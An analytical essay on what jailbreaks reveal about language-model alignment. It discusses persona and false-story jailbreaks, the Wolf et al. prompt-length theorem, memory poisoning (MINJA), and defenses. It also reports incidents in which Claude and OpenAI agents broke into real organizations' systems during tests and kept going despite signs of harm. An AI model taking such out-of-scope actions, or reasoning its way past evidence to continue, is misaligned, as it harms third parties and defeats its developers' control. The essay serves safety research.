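Comparing a chatbot to a knife is misleading in one respect, because nobody trains a knife to refuse. The chatbot that helped the bomb-maker did what its developer had trained it not to do, so it is misaligned with the developer even if it is aligned with the user. Counting everything a user asks for as aligned behavior would also make it nearly impossible for any chatbot to be misaligned.

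How strongly a jailbreak supports a claim about a model's alignment depends on how much effort it takes. We wouldn't call someone violent who attacks people only after being drugged, but we would if a mild insult were enough. Similarly, a jailbreak that needs weeks of expert work is weaker evidence about a model's dispositions than one that a user could find by accident. The argument that jailbreaks show misuse rather than misalignment is therefore strongest for elaborate attacks, and surveys that draw conclusions about alignment should report how much effort each attack took.

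Jailbreaks can't show that a model misbehaves when no one is trying to make it do so. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes insulted users and tried to manipulate them, apparently without anyone having prompted it to. Neither Microsoft nor the users wanted this, so it is much closer to an alignment failure than a jailbreak is.

### Whether a jailbroken model could still have good values

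A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that an agent can do something terrible without having bad values. The commenter's example is the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys an alien planet in a battle that adults have told him is a simulation. Another commenter replies that jailbreaks are different because the model knows that what it is doing is bad.

A third commenter points out that many jailbreaks do rely on a false story, often one that would justify answering if it were true. For example, a user might falsely claim that a loved one has died and say that the forbidden text is comforting and already familiar. A model that accepts this story is gullible, but its moral judgment of the situation described may be reasonable. The commenter adds that such stories could work only on a model that has absorbed some moral system, since otherwise a moral reason wouldn't affect its response.

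This explanation fits attacks that give the model reasons to answer, but not encodings or strings of gibberish, which contain no story. The commenters disagree about which kind is more common, and none of them gives counts. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the part of a story that justifies answering while keeping its length and strangeness. A much higher refusal rate would mean the model had been responding to the justification, while an unchanged rate would mean the story had worked as a disguise.

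The same commenter also objects that some jailbreaks change which character the model plays. A language model can write in the voice of many characters, and developers train it to play a helpful, harmless assistant by default. If a jailbreak gets it to play another character, then on this account the assistant is still aligned but is no longer the one answering. Alignment would then be a property of each character rather than of the model as a whole.

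The post's writer accepts much of this but replies that safety depends on the whole model. Alignment by default would require that it be easy both to train a well-behaved character and to keep it in control when users try to displace it. The writer considers jailbreaks strong evidence that keeping the character in control is not easy, but only weak evidence that training it is not easy. The commenter agrees about keeping it in control. Separating these two questions seems right. The persona account has also become less useful for explaining jailbreaks in general, since Luo and Han found that well-known persona attacks had almost stopped working on two models that other disguises could still get past. Defenders of the account could reply that long conversations also shift the character gradually, but they would need to measure that shift.

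The simplest objection is that jailbreaks show only a lack of robustness. The post argues in a footnote that this doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. But a model can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. In Kwon's experiments, strengthening the model's own signal for harm restored many refusals. This looks more like a weak connection between recognizing harm and acting on it than like a rival goal.

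How much a jailbreak should change someone's mind about a model's goals depends on how often they would expect one to work on a model with good goals. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{bad goals} \mid \text{jailbreak})}{P(\text{good goals} \mid \text{jailbreak})} = \frac{P(\text{jailbreak} \mid \text{bad goals})}{P(\text{jailbreak} \mid \text{good goals})} \times \frac{P(\text{bad goals})}{P(\text{good goals})}.$$

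Suppose a reader thinks a model is 50% likely to have bad goals, and expects a working jailbreak to turn up for 99% of models with bad goals and 90% of models with good ones. Finding one should raise that probability only to about 52%. For a reader who expects good goals to nearly always prevent jailbreaks, and so expects one for only 10% of models with good goals, it should rise to about 91%. The same experimental result can therefore support different conclusions, depending on how often a reader expects models with good goals to be jailbroken. I find 90% more plausible than 10%, because well-meaning people are fairly easy to fool and an attacker gets far more tries at a model than at a person.

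### What Wolf and colleagues proved

Some writers claim it has been mathematically proven that jailbreaks can never be eliminated, usually citing *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes alignment as removing undesired behaviors, which defines it by behavior rather than goals.

Each sentence gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness, and a model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. Wolf and colleagues then treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

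$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone has written a prompt. A prompt $s$ changes this weight to

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}.$$

Text that the bad component is much more likely to produce gives that component more influence over what comes next. Suppose its initial weight, $\alpha$, is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under the bad component. After six sentences the two components have about equal weight, and after eight the bad one has 99% of the total.

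The main theorem depends on two substantial assumptions. The bad component must keep an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable, so that however long the text gets, their predictions for the next sentence differ on average by more than a fixed amount $\beta$. Under these assumptions, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and it needs at most about

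$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences. Making bad behavior rarer lengthens the prompt only slowly, because the formula contains the logarithm of $\alpha$.

Any model can be split into two components, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The other assumptions could easily fail. For instance, the component that writes villains' dialogue in fiction wouldn't stay bad after every prompt if it started refusing when a prompt turned into a real request.

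Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't isolate the model's actual bad component, so they had a copy fine-tuned to behave badly write the prompts. The original model's behavior deteriorated over about three sentences, as their fitted curve suggested, and a preset prompt asking for good behavior delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a real model, but it tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so it doesn't show that the mechanism would extract dangerous instructions.

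"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" conjectures that RLHF may make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out. In the paper's framework, $\alpha$ is the weight of the badly behaved component of a language model's output distribution, and $\beta$ measures how distinguishable that component is from the rest. The prompt length sufficient to elicit bad behavior includes the term $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$. The paper's estimate of $\beta$ was about five times as high for the RLHF model as for the pretrained one. If training cut $\alpha$ from one in a hundred to one in a million, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ would triple, but a fivefold rise in $\beta$ would still make the whole term 40% smaller.

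The theorem guarantees only a prompt that makes the model behave about as badly as its bad component does on average. If that component produces a sentence scoring −1 in 60% of cases and +1 in the other 40%, its average is −0.2, and the theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's average score about that low. It guarantees near-certain misbehavior only if some component misbehaves nearly all the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post called the theorem "solid mathematical proof that jailbreaking cannot be fixed" and wrote that a long enough prompt could bring the probability of any behavior arbitrarily close to 1, but retracted the claim about probability after rereading the paper.

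The prompt brings out a whole kind of behavior rather than one stored sentence, so another commenter understates the result by dismissing it as showing that a model can repeat what it has already said. The same commenter argues more convincingly that the existence of a bad input doesn't make defense hopeless. Every password-protected system has an input that opens it, and its security depends on how hard that input is to find. Wolf and colleagues themselves say that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model.

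The theorem also applies only to a fixed model that an attacker can influence solely through text. It implies that preset instructions and choosing the best of several replies only force the attacker to use a longer prompt. It doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the reply. Models with excellent goals and models with terrible goals could both satisfy its assumptions, so the theorem can't be used to determine which kind of goals a model has.

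### Misbehavior without an attacker

Cases where nobody is trying to make a model misbehave provide better evidence about its goals than jailbreaks do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

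Anthropic first reported three of these incidents in July 2026 and described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, after further tests, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. Although Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, its revised judgment was harsher than its first.

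These incidents closely resemble *Ender's Game*, and the September assessment shows how to check whether an agent was deceived. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its steps.

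Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them. A false belief therefore doesn't fully explain what it did. The model stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told outright that it was connected to a live public system, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays. That it stopped when told this suggests it wasn't completely indifferent to real harm.

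The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but barely questioned its assumption that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when replays included clues that the attack was unauthorized. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real, but usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation.

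Testers outside Anthropic saw similar behavior. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. If both counts cover the same tests, the other models did so in one of 79 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

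Hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents joined in despite realizing that the attack was out of scope and unethical. No human had persuaded them to join, but they did receive requests from one another.

All of this is stronger evidence about goals than a jailbreak, because no user wanted the break-ins. The evidence is still limited, because the tests switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards and asked the models to hack something. Anthropic also found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it was doing. Anthropic uses "misaligned" to mean only that the models pursued the task in ways their developer didn't intend, which is a claim about how they weighed the task against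 harm to others.

The behavior also varied a lot with training. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The models did this only after saying that something about the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation. Anthropic had left some alignment training out of Mythos 5 and now calls that a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version with more of this training had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Jailbreak success rates couldn't have revealed this problem, because they measure what a model does when a user asks for harm.

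### Which claims jailbreaks support

The table sets out how much support jailbreaks give to claims that surveys commonly make, and what would test each claim better.

| Claim | Support from jailbreaks | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks its developer's policy on some inputs | Strong, since one verified success is enough | None needed |
| The model isn't robust against a determined attacker | Strong for the version tested | Attacks designed for its defenses, with the effort recorded |
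| The model learned a narrower rule than its developer intended | Moderate, since another goal may have overridden the right rule | Families of attack held out of training |
| Capable models don't automatically apply simple values everywhere | Moderate, and strongest for cheap attacks on models that recognize the harm | The same values tested in unfamiliar situations with no attacker |
| The model has goals its developer didn't intend | Weak, since good goals don't prevent gullibility | Choices the model makes when nobody asks for harm |
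| The model would cause harm on its own initiative | None | Long, realistic tasks in which causing harm would help it succeed |
| No training could ever stop jailbreaks | None from examples, and conditional support from Wolf and colleagues | A proof whose assumptions hold for real models |

The claim that "jailbreaks show that language models are misaligned" could mean almost any row of this table. The evidence supports the claim that these models' refusals don't hold up under attack. For claims about goals, the 2026 incidents are more relevant evidence, but surveys that cite them should mention that the models were doing a hacking exercise at the time.

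## How to trace a survey's research recommendations to its reading

Most surveys end with recommendations for researchers and developers. Some of these recommendations rest on the evidence, and some rest on whether the writers see jailbreaks as a security problem or as a failure of safety training. A reader can tell them apart by asking whether the writers would still have made each recommendation if they had taken the other view of the same evidence.

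Advice to test a defense with attacks designed to beat it makes sense under either reading, so it doesn't need support from one of them. Advice to add more languages to the safety data depends on the training reading, because a writer who saw the same translated attacks as a security problem would more likely suggest translating each message before a filter checks it. Advice that depends on a reading is only as good as the case for that reading.

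A recommendation may survive the reversal test only because it is too vague for anyone to reject. It may also fail to fit the survey's own diagnosis, so it helps to check whether it would fix the fault the survey describes.

### Six surveys under the test

| Survey | Diagnosis | Recommendation | With the reading reversed | Does it follow from the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Attacks work better and need less knowledge of the model | Effective defenses | Unchanged, because it names no defense | Yes, but it would follow from almost any diagnosis |
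| Peláez-González and colleagues | Preference data can't cover all that a model learned in pretraining | Much broader preference data | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Partly, since gaps would remain |
| Anwar and colleagues, on finetuning | Finetuning changes models superficially | Finetuning that generalizes better, supervised reasoning, unlearning | Filters and monitoring | Yes |
| Anwar and colleagues, on security | Users can get around a model's restrictions | Secure systems built around models that aren't robust | Repair of the model itself | Yes, for the product |
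| Xu and colleagues | Models share a weakness in how they generate text | Live benchmarks, disclosure, layered defenses | Unchanged | No, since none of these changes how models generate text |
| Mia and colleagues | Safe final replies can hide unsafe steps | Protection for an agent's memory, tools and actions | Safety training on agent tasks | Yes, though they didn't test the remedy |
| Zhou, Sun and Meng | Uneven training data, learned habits, limits of attention and generation | A search for further kinds of attack | Unchanged | Weakly |

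Yi and colleagues find that attackers need less and less knowledge of a model's internals. They could have drawn the sharper conclusion that keeping those internals secret protects the model less, as Peláez-González and colleagues do in a list of lessons at the end of their survey.

Anwar and colleagues hold both readings, so their survey includes research questions with contrasting outlooks. Asking how to build a secure system around a model that isn't robust makes sense only if one expects the model to stay vulnerable for some time, while asking how to improve finetuning reflects a hope that it won't.

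Mia and colleagues link a finding to a recommendation most closely. In one of their tests, the MINJA attack used ordinary messages to plant harmful text in an agent's memory. The agent retrieved the planted text every time, and the judge rated more than 91% of the memory as unsafe, but harmful final replies rose only from seven of the 52 tasks to nine. When the agent checked its own answers, harmful final replies fell to zero, but about 96% of the memory was still unsafe.

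This is good evidence that a defense on the final reply doesn't protect the memory. The experiment doesn't show whether guarding the memory works, because all the defenses it tested worked on the model's prompts and replies. Someone who reads jailbreaks as a failure of safety training would also ask whether the model's training had included agent tasks, since Kutasov and colleagues found that gap in Anthropic's safety training.

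### Advice that both readings support

Adaptive evaluation is the clearest case of a recommendation that fits both readings. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues criticize the usual practice of testing defenses on a fixed set of attack strings or with weak automated searches, and show that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defenses tested this way. A security engineer wants adaptive tests because real attackers adapt, while someone studying safety training wants them because a model that refuses every attack on a fixed list may have learned to refuse only those attacks.

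Both sides also need reliable judges. Xu and colleagues suggest panels of specialist judges, such as one for potential harm and another for privacy, with a further step to settle disagreements. They worry about how much computation this would take, and their tests support that concern. Llama Guard was 47 times as fast as the most accurate judge, which already combined several models.

Both readings also support layered defenses, but for different reasons. Xu and colleagues want to combine finetuning, filters that run while the model is in use, and monitoring after release. Layers help under the security reading because an attack that gets past one may fail against another. Under the training-failure reading, the outer layers are mainly a stopgap while researchers repair the model. Two surveys can therefore both recommend "defense in depth" and disagree about what to fund. Readers can check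 whether any of the recommended layers would change what the model learned.

### Advice that divides them

The security reading mostly leads to measures around the model, of which filters are the best known. Another is coordinated disclosure, where a person who finds a jailbreak reports it privately and gives the company time to respond before publishing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls on the leading companies to give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find. Even a narrow jailbreak can have large consequences. According to AI Frontiers, an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

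A live benchmark adds new attacks as people discover them, so a developer can't score well just by training on last year's attacks. Xu and colleagues want research groups to jointly maintain a public one that collects attacks, defenses and test procedures. Developers can train on a public collection too, so the maintainers would need to hold some attacks back until each test.

Engineers protect an agent by putting checks between its parts. The system might record where each item in its memory came from, refuse to follow instructions found on a web page, or wait for a person's approval before sending money. These checks can work even if the model has been fooled.

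The training-failure reading leads to changes in the model:

- Changed pretraining puts descriptions and examples of good behavior into the text that a model learns from first, or leaves dangerous material out. Later safety training then has less to overcome.
- Supervision of reasoning rewards good steps on the way to an answer as well as a good answer. The hope is that the model learns why it should refuse and can apply the reason to a new disguise.
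- Training on internal states targets the activity that precedes a harmful reply. Developers find activity typical of harmful answers and train the model away from it, whatever the wording of the request.
- Studies of generalization use tests on held-out attacks to find out which methods teach the wider rule.

Research on a model's internal activity can fit either interpretation, since a probe can read that activity to filter out a message, or training can alter it to repair the model. Xu and colleagues recommend both in a single sentence. They also propose a defense that would track a prompt's effect from layer to layer and correct the activity before the model writes anything harmful. Their plots of a deep layer make the idea plausible, because harmless prompts sit close together and jailbreak prompts fall in a separate region. But an attacker who knew about the defense would look for jailbreak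 prompts that stay in the harmless region.

### What each side would count as success

A filter that stops every attack is a success on the security reading, but it doesn't show how to make a model refuse, which is the problem on the training-failure reading. If a new training method cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks from 80% to 20% without increasing refusals of harmless requests, it would be a major advance for research on generalization. It might still not be enough for security, since an attacker with five independent tries would get an answer about two times in three.

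If jailbreaks are a security problem, a natural measure is the cost of breaking a product, which FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates. Even then, a good score has limited meaning, because FAR.AI's Adam Gleave regards the test as a minimum standard for any deployed model, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

The two measures would also lead funders to support different work. A funder who followed only the security reading would have little reason to pay for research into why refusals fail, as long as something else caught the failures. That would be a poor choice for open-weight models, whose users can switch off any filter. Someone guided only by the training-failure reading would neglect reporting channels, account bans and limits on what agents may do. Those protect people from models already in use, and better training could take a long time. Rando and colleagues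 note that a decade of research has made slow progress even on toy problems such as small changes to an image.

### Deep diagnoses with patches for remedies

Xu and colleagues trace jailbreaks to the way language models generate text, and write that a solution demands "rethinking safety at the level of generative modeling itself". In their closing section, they recommend better benchmarks, disclosure, monitoring and an automated cycle in which one AI system attacks a model and developers retrain it on the successful attacks, but they don't propose a way to rethink safety at that level. The cycle could be useful, but it only speeds up patching unless the retrained model also resists attacks that the attacker never tried. The nearest thing to a deeper remedy is training models to reason about safety, which also happens after pretraining.

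The survey's summary of the experiments also leans toward filters, partly for their low overhead. But CircuitBreaker, which retrains the model, added 0.2 seconds to each reply, while Hidden State Guard, the most effective filter, added 3.2 seconds. A developer who wanted both safety and speed could reasonably start with retraining.

Zhou, Sun and Meng write that the type of weakness should determine the type of remedy, such as a change of architecture or better data. They match four weaknesses with seven defenses. Two of the defenses change the training data, by covering more languages and subjects and by adding examples of role play and appeals to authority. The other five detect, divide up or check text while the model runs. None changes the architecture, although Zhou, Sun and Meng blame architectural limits for two of the four weaknesses.

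Their suggestions for future research follow even less from the diagnosis. They criticize the field for reacting to attacks, then mostly propose looking for more of them, for example in specialist jargon or in the extra data that AI companies provide to customers. One suggestion that does fit the diagnosis is to separate the effects of long prompts from those of distracting prompts. Many jailbreaks use prompts that are both, so separating the effects would help explain why the attacks work.

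The mismatch in the survey by Peláez-González and colleagues is subtler. They call the gaps in preference data structural, then conclude that reducing them will require substantially broader and more diverse preference data. More data would shrink the gaps, but by their own argument it can't remove them. One of their open questions, about new training strategies that could reduce the problem at scale, fits their diagnosis better.

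They also hope for training that avoids conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness altogether. Some of those conflicts arise from real situations, as with the question about mixing cleaning products, so training can set which goal takes priority but can't remove the conflict.

A survey can reasonably recommend a patch for a deep problem, since the deep remedy may not exist yet, but it should say that the patch treats the symptom. Treating jailbreaks as a security problem can also lead to deep remedies. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares safety finetuning to internet routing, where engineers likewise had to add security to an existing design. It says the best solution for one class of software flaws is to switch to programming languages in which they can't occur, or to prove the code correct at enormous cost. For language models, the same reasoning favors a new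 design over another filter.

### Which new attacks are worth finding

Many surveys recommend more research on attacks. Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), thinks the field already has too much of it. He compares jailbreak research to the competition for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. He says a typical paper takes a model with a known weakness and raises the success rate by 5% with a small variation on a known attack.

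He prefers the example of buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes more data than fits in the space it has set aside. After the original paper on exploiting them, the important work in security found fundamentally different exploits or built defenses, and researchers didn't write hundreds more papers about the same trick. By that standard, a jailbreak paper should break a defense that people believe is robust, reveal a new kind of vulnerability, or study a new setting such as agents, rather than present another fictional scenario or encoding.

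Rando draws on both readings. He calls refusal a security feature and jailbreaks a way to test it, but he also sees jailbreaks as a test of how well developers can make models behave as intended. His advice passes the reversal test, since neither a security team nor a training team learns much from one more role-play prompt after dozens like it. The advice counts against some of Zhou, Sun and Meng's proposals, such as searching for unexplored notations, but supports their proposal to check what new company services reveal to attackers.

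The version on ICLR Blogposts records three replies from colleagues, with his answers:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's impact, so reviewers should help. He agrees, but thinks that writing down criteria still encourages people to reflect.
- Incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. He largely agrees, but would rather those people worked on more promising problems where they can.
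- Systems may really be getting more robust. He accepts this in practice, but adds that the secrecy of closed products makes it harder to tell whether anyone understands the underlying problem better.

The reply about incremental work seems the strongest, because a student can learn a great deal from a modest attack paper. That is a reason to write one, but little reason for a survey to recommend that the whole field write more.

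In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (July 2026), Zhou, Lu and colleagues measure what attacks contribute by how much they improve a defense. They build a defense from examples of a set of attacks $S$, test it on separate jailbreak prompts, and give the result a score $v(S)$ between 0 and 1.

The value of one attack depends on the others in the set, because two attacks that expose the same weakness add little to each other. They therefore use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an attack's contribution over every order in which someone could add the $n$ attacks:

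$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of attacks that come before attack $i$ in the order $\pi$. Suppose the score is 0.2 with no examples, 0.6 with attack A, 0.5 with attack B and 0.7 with both. Attack A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.3. The value of B is 0.2.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues ranked ten kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B by how often each broke the undefended model, then by the score of a defense built from that attack alone. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.215. Optimized suffixes, which are strings found by a search program, broke the model most often, with a 62% success rate, but the defense built from them ranked seventh. Role play never broke the model, yet its defense ranked second.

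This is weaker evidence about safety training than the paper's title suggests. The experiment's defense puts examples of attacks and refusals in the prompt and does not change the model's parameters. With ten attacks, a correlation of 0.215 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.7. The scores for role play (0.890) and suffixes (0.846) were also close.

They did retrain a model, Qwen2.5-7B, in another experiment, but it didn't test whether success rate is a poor guide to an attack's value in training. Their prediction model, fitted to the scores for 150 sets of attacks, explained about 83% of the variation in scores among other sets. A developer could therefore estimate the value of each attack without retraining on all 1,024 possible sets.

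Finally, they looked for the best two or four attacks to use as examples, again in the prompt, for Ministral-3-8B. The score was based 80% on resistance to jailbreaks and 20% on willingness to answer harmless requests.

| Way of choosing the attacks | Score with two | Score with four |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average of five sets | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Search for the best set | 0.854 | 0.940 |

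With no defense, the score was 0.196. Choosing two attacks by success rate did slightly worse than chance, but choosing four did far better and included three of the four that the search picked. Success rate therefore seems to be a partial guide to an attack's value.

A survey that recommends collecting more attacks could adopt the same standard and recommend checking whether new attacks improve a defense against other kinds of attacks. To test the training-failure reading, researchers would need to repeat the Llama experiment with real safety training that excludes whole families of attacks.

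### Rewriting a conclusion that overreaches

Suppose a survey ends with this sentence: "Jailbreaks prove that alignment is superficial, so better filters are needed."

The first half is too strong, because different jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses and "alignment" could mean several things. The word "so" is a separate problem. If alignment were superficial, the most direct remedy would be better training, and even if it were deep, a company with determined attackers would still want a filter. The recommendation still holds when the diagnosis is reversed, so the diagnosis doesn't support it.

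A better version separates what researchers found, what it suggests and what to do about it:

When Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin its replies with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. The rate fell to 2.8% after they trained it on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This suggests that the model's refusals depended heavily on the first few words of a reply, but it doesn't show that newer models have the same weakness or that every jailbreak exploits it. Developers of similar models should try this kind of training, then test it on attacks that they left out of the training data. Companies that offer chatbots should also screen messages and replies, whatever makes the jailbreaks work. Xin and colleagues found that a reasoning model used as a filter let through at most 4% of attempts with each attack on GPT-4o.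 However, it also flagged 14% of a set of difficult but harmless requests, and most of the attackers weren't trying to beat a filter.

Each recommendation now has its own support, so evidence against one doesn't undermine the other. The advice to developers would no longer be needed if later work shows that newer models recover from harmful openings without this training. The advice about filters would fail if adaptive attacks turn out to defeat the filter easily.

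The revision is much longer than the original, and an abstract may have room for only a sentence or two. A shorter version can still keep the parts separate: "Some open models stop refusing when an attacker controls the first words of a reply, and training on such cases helps. Filters can block harmful replies whatever the cause, but they need testing against attackers who know about them."
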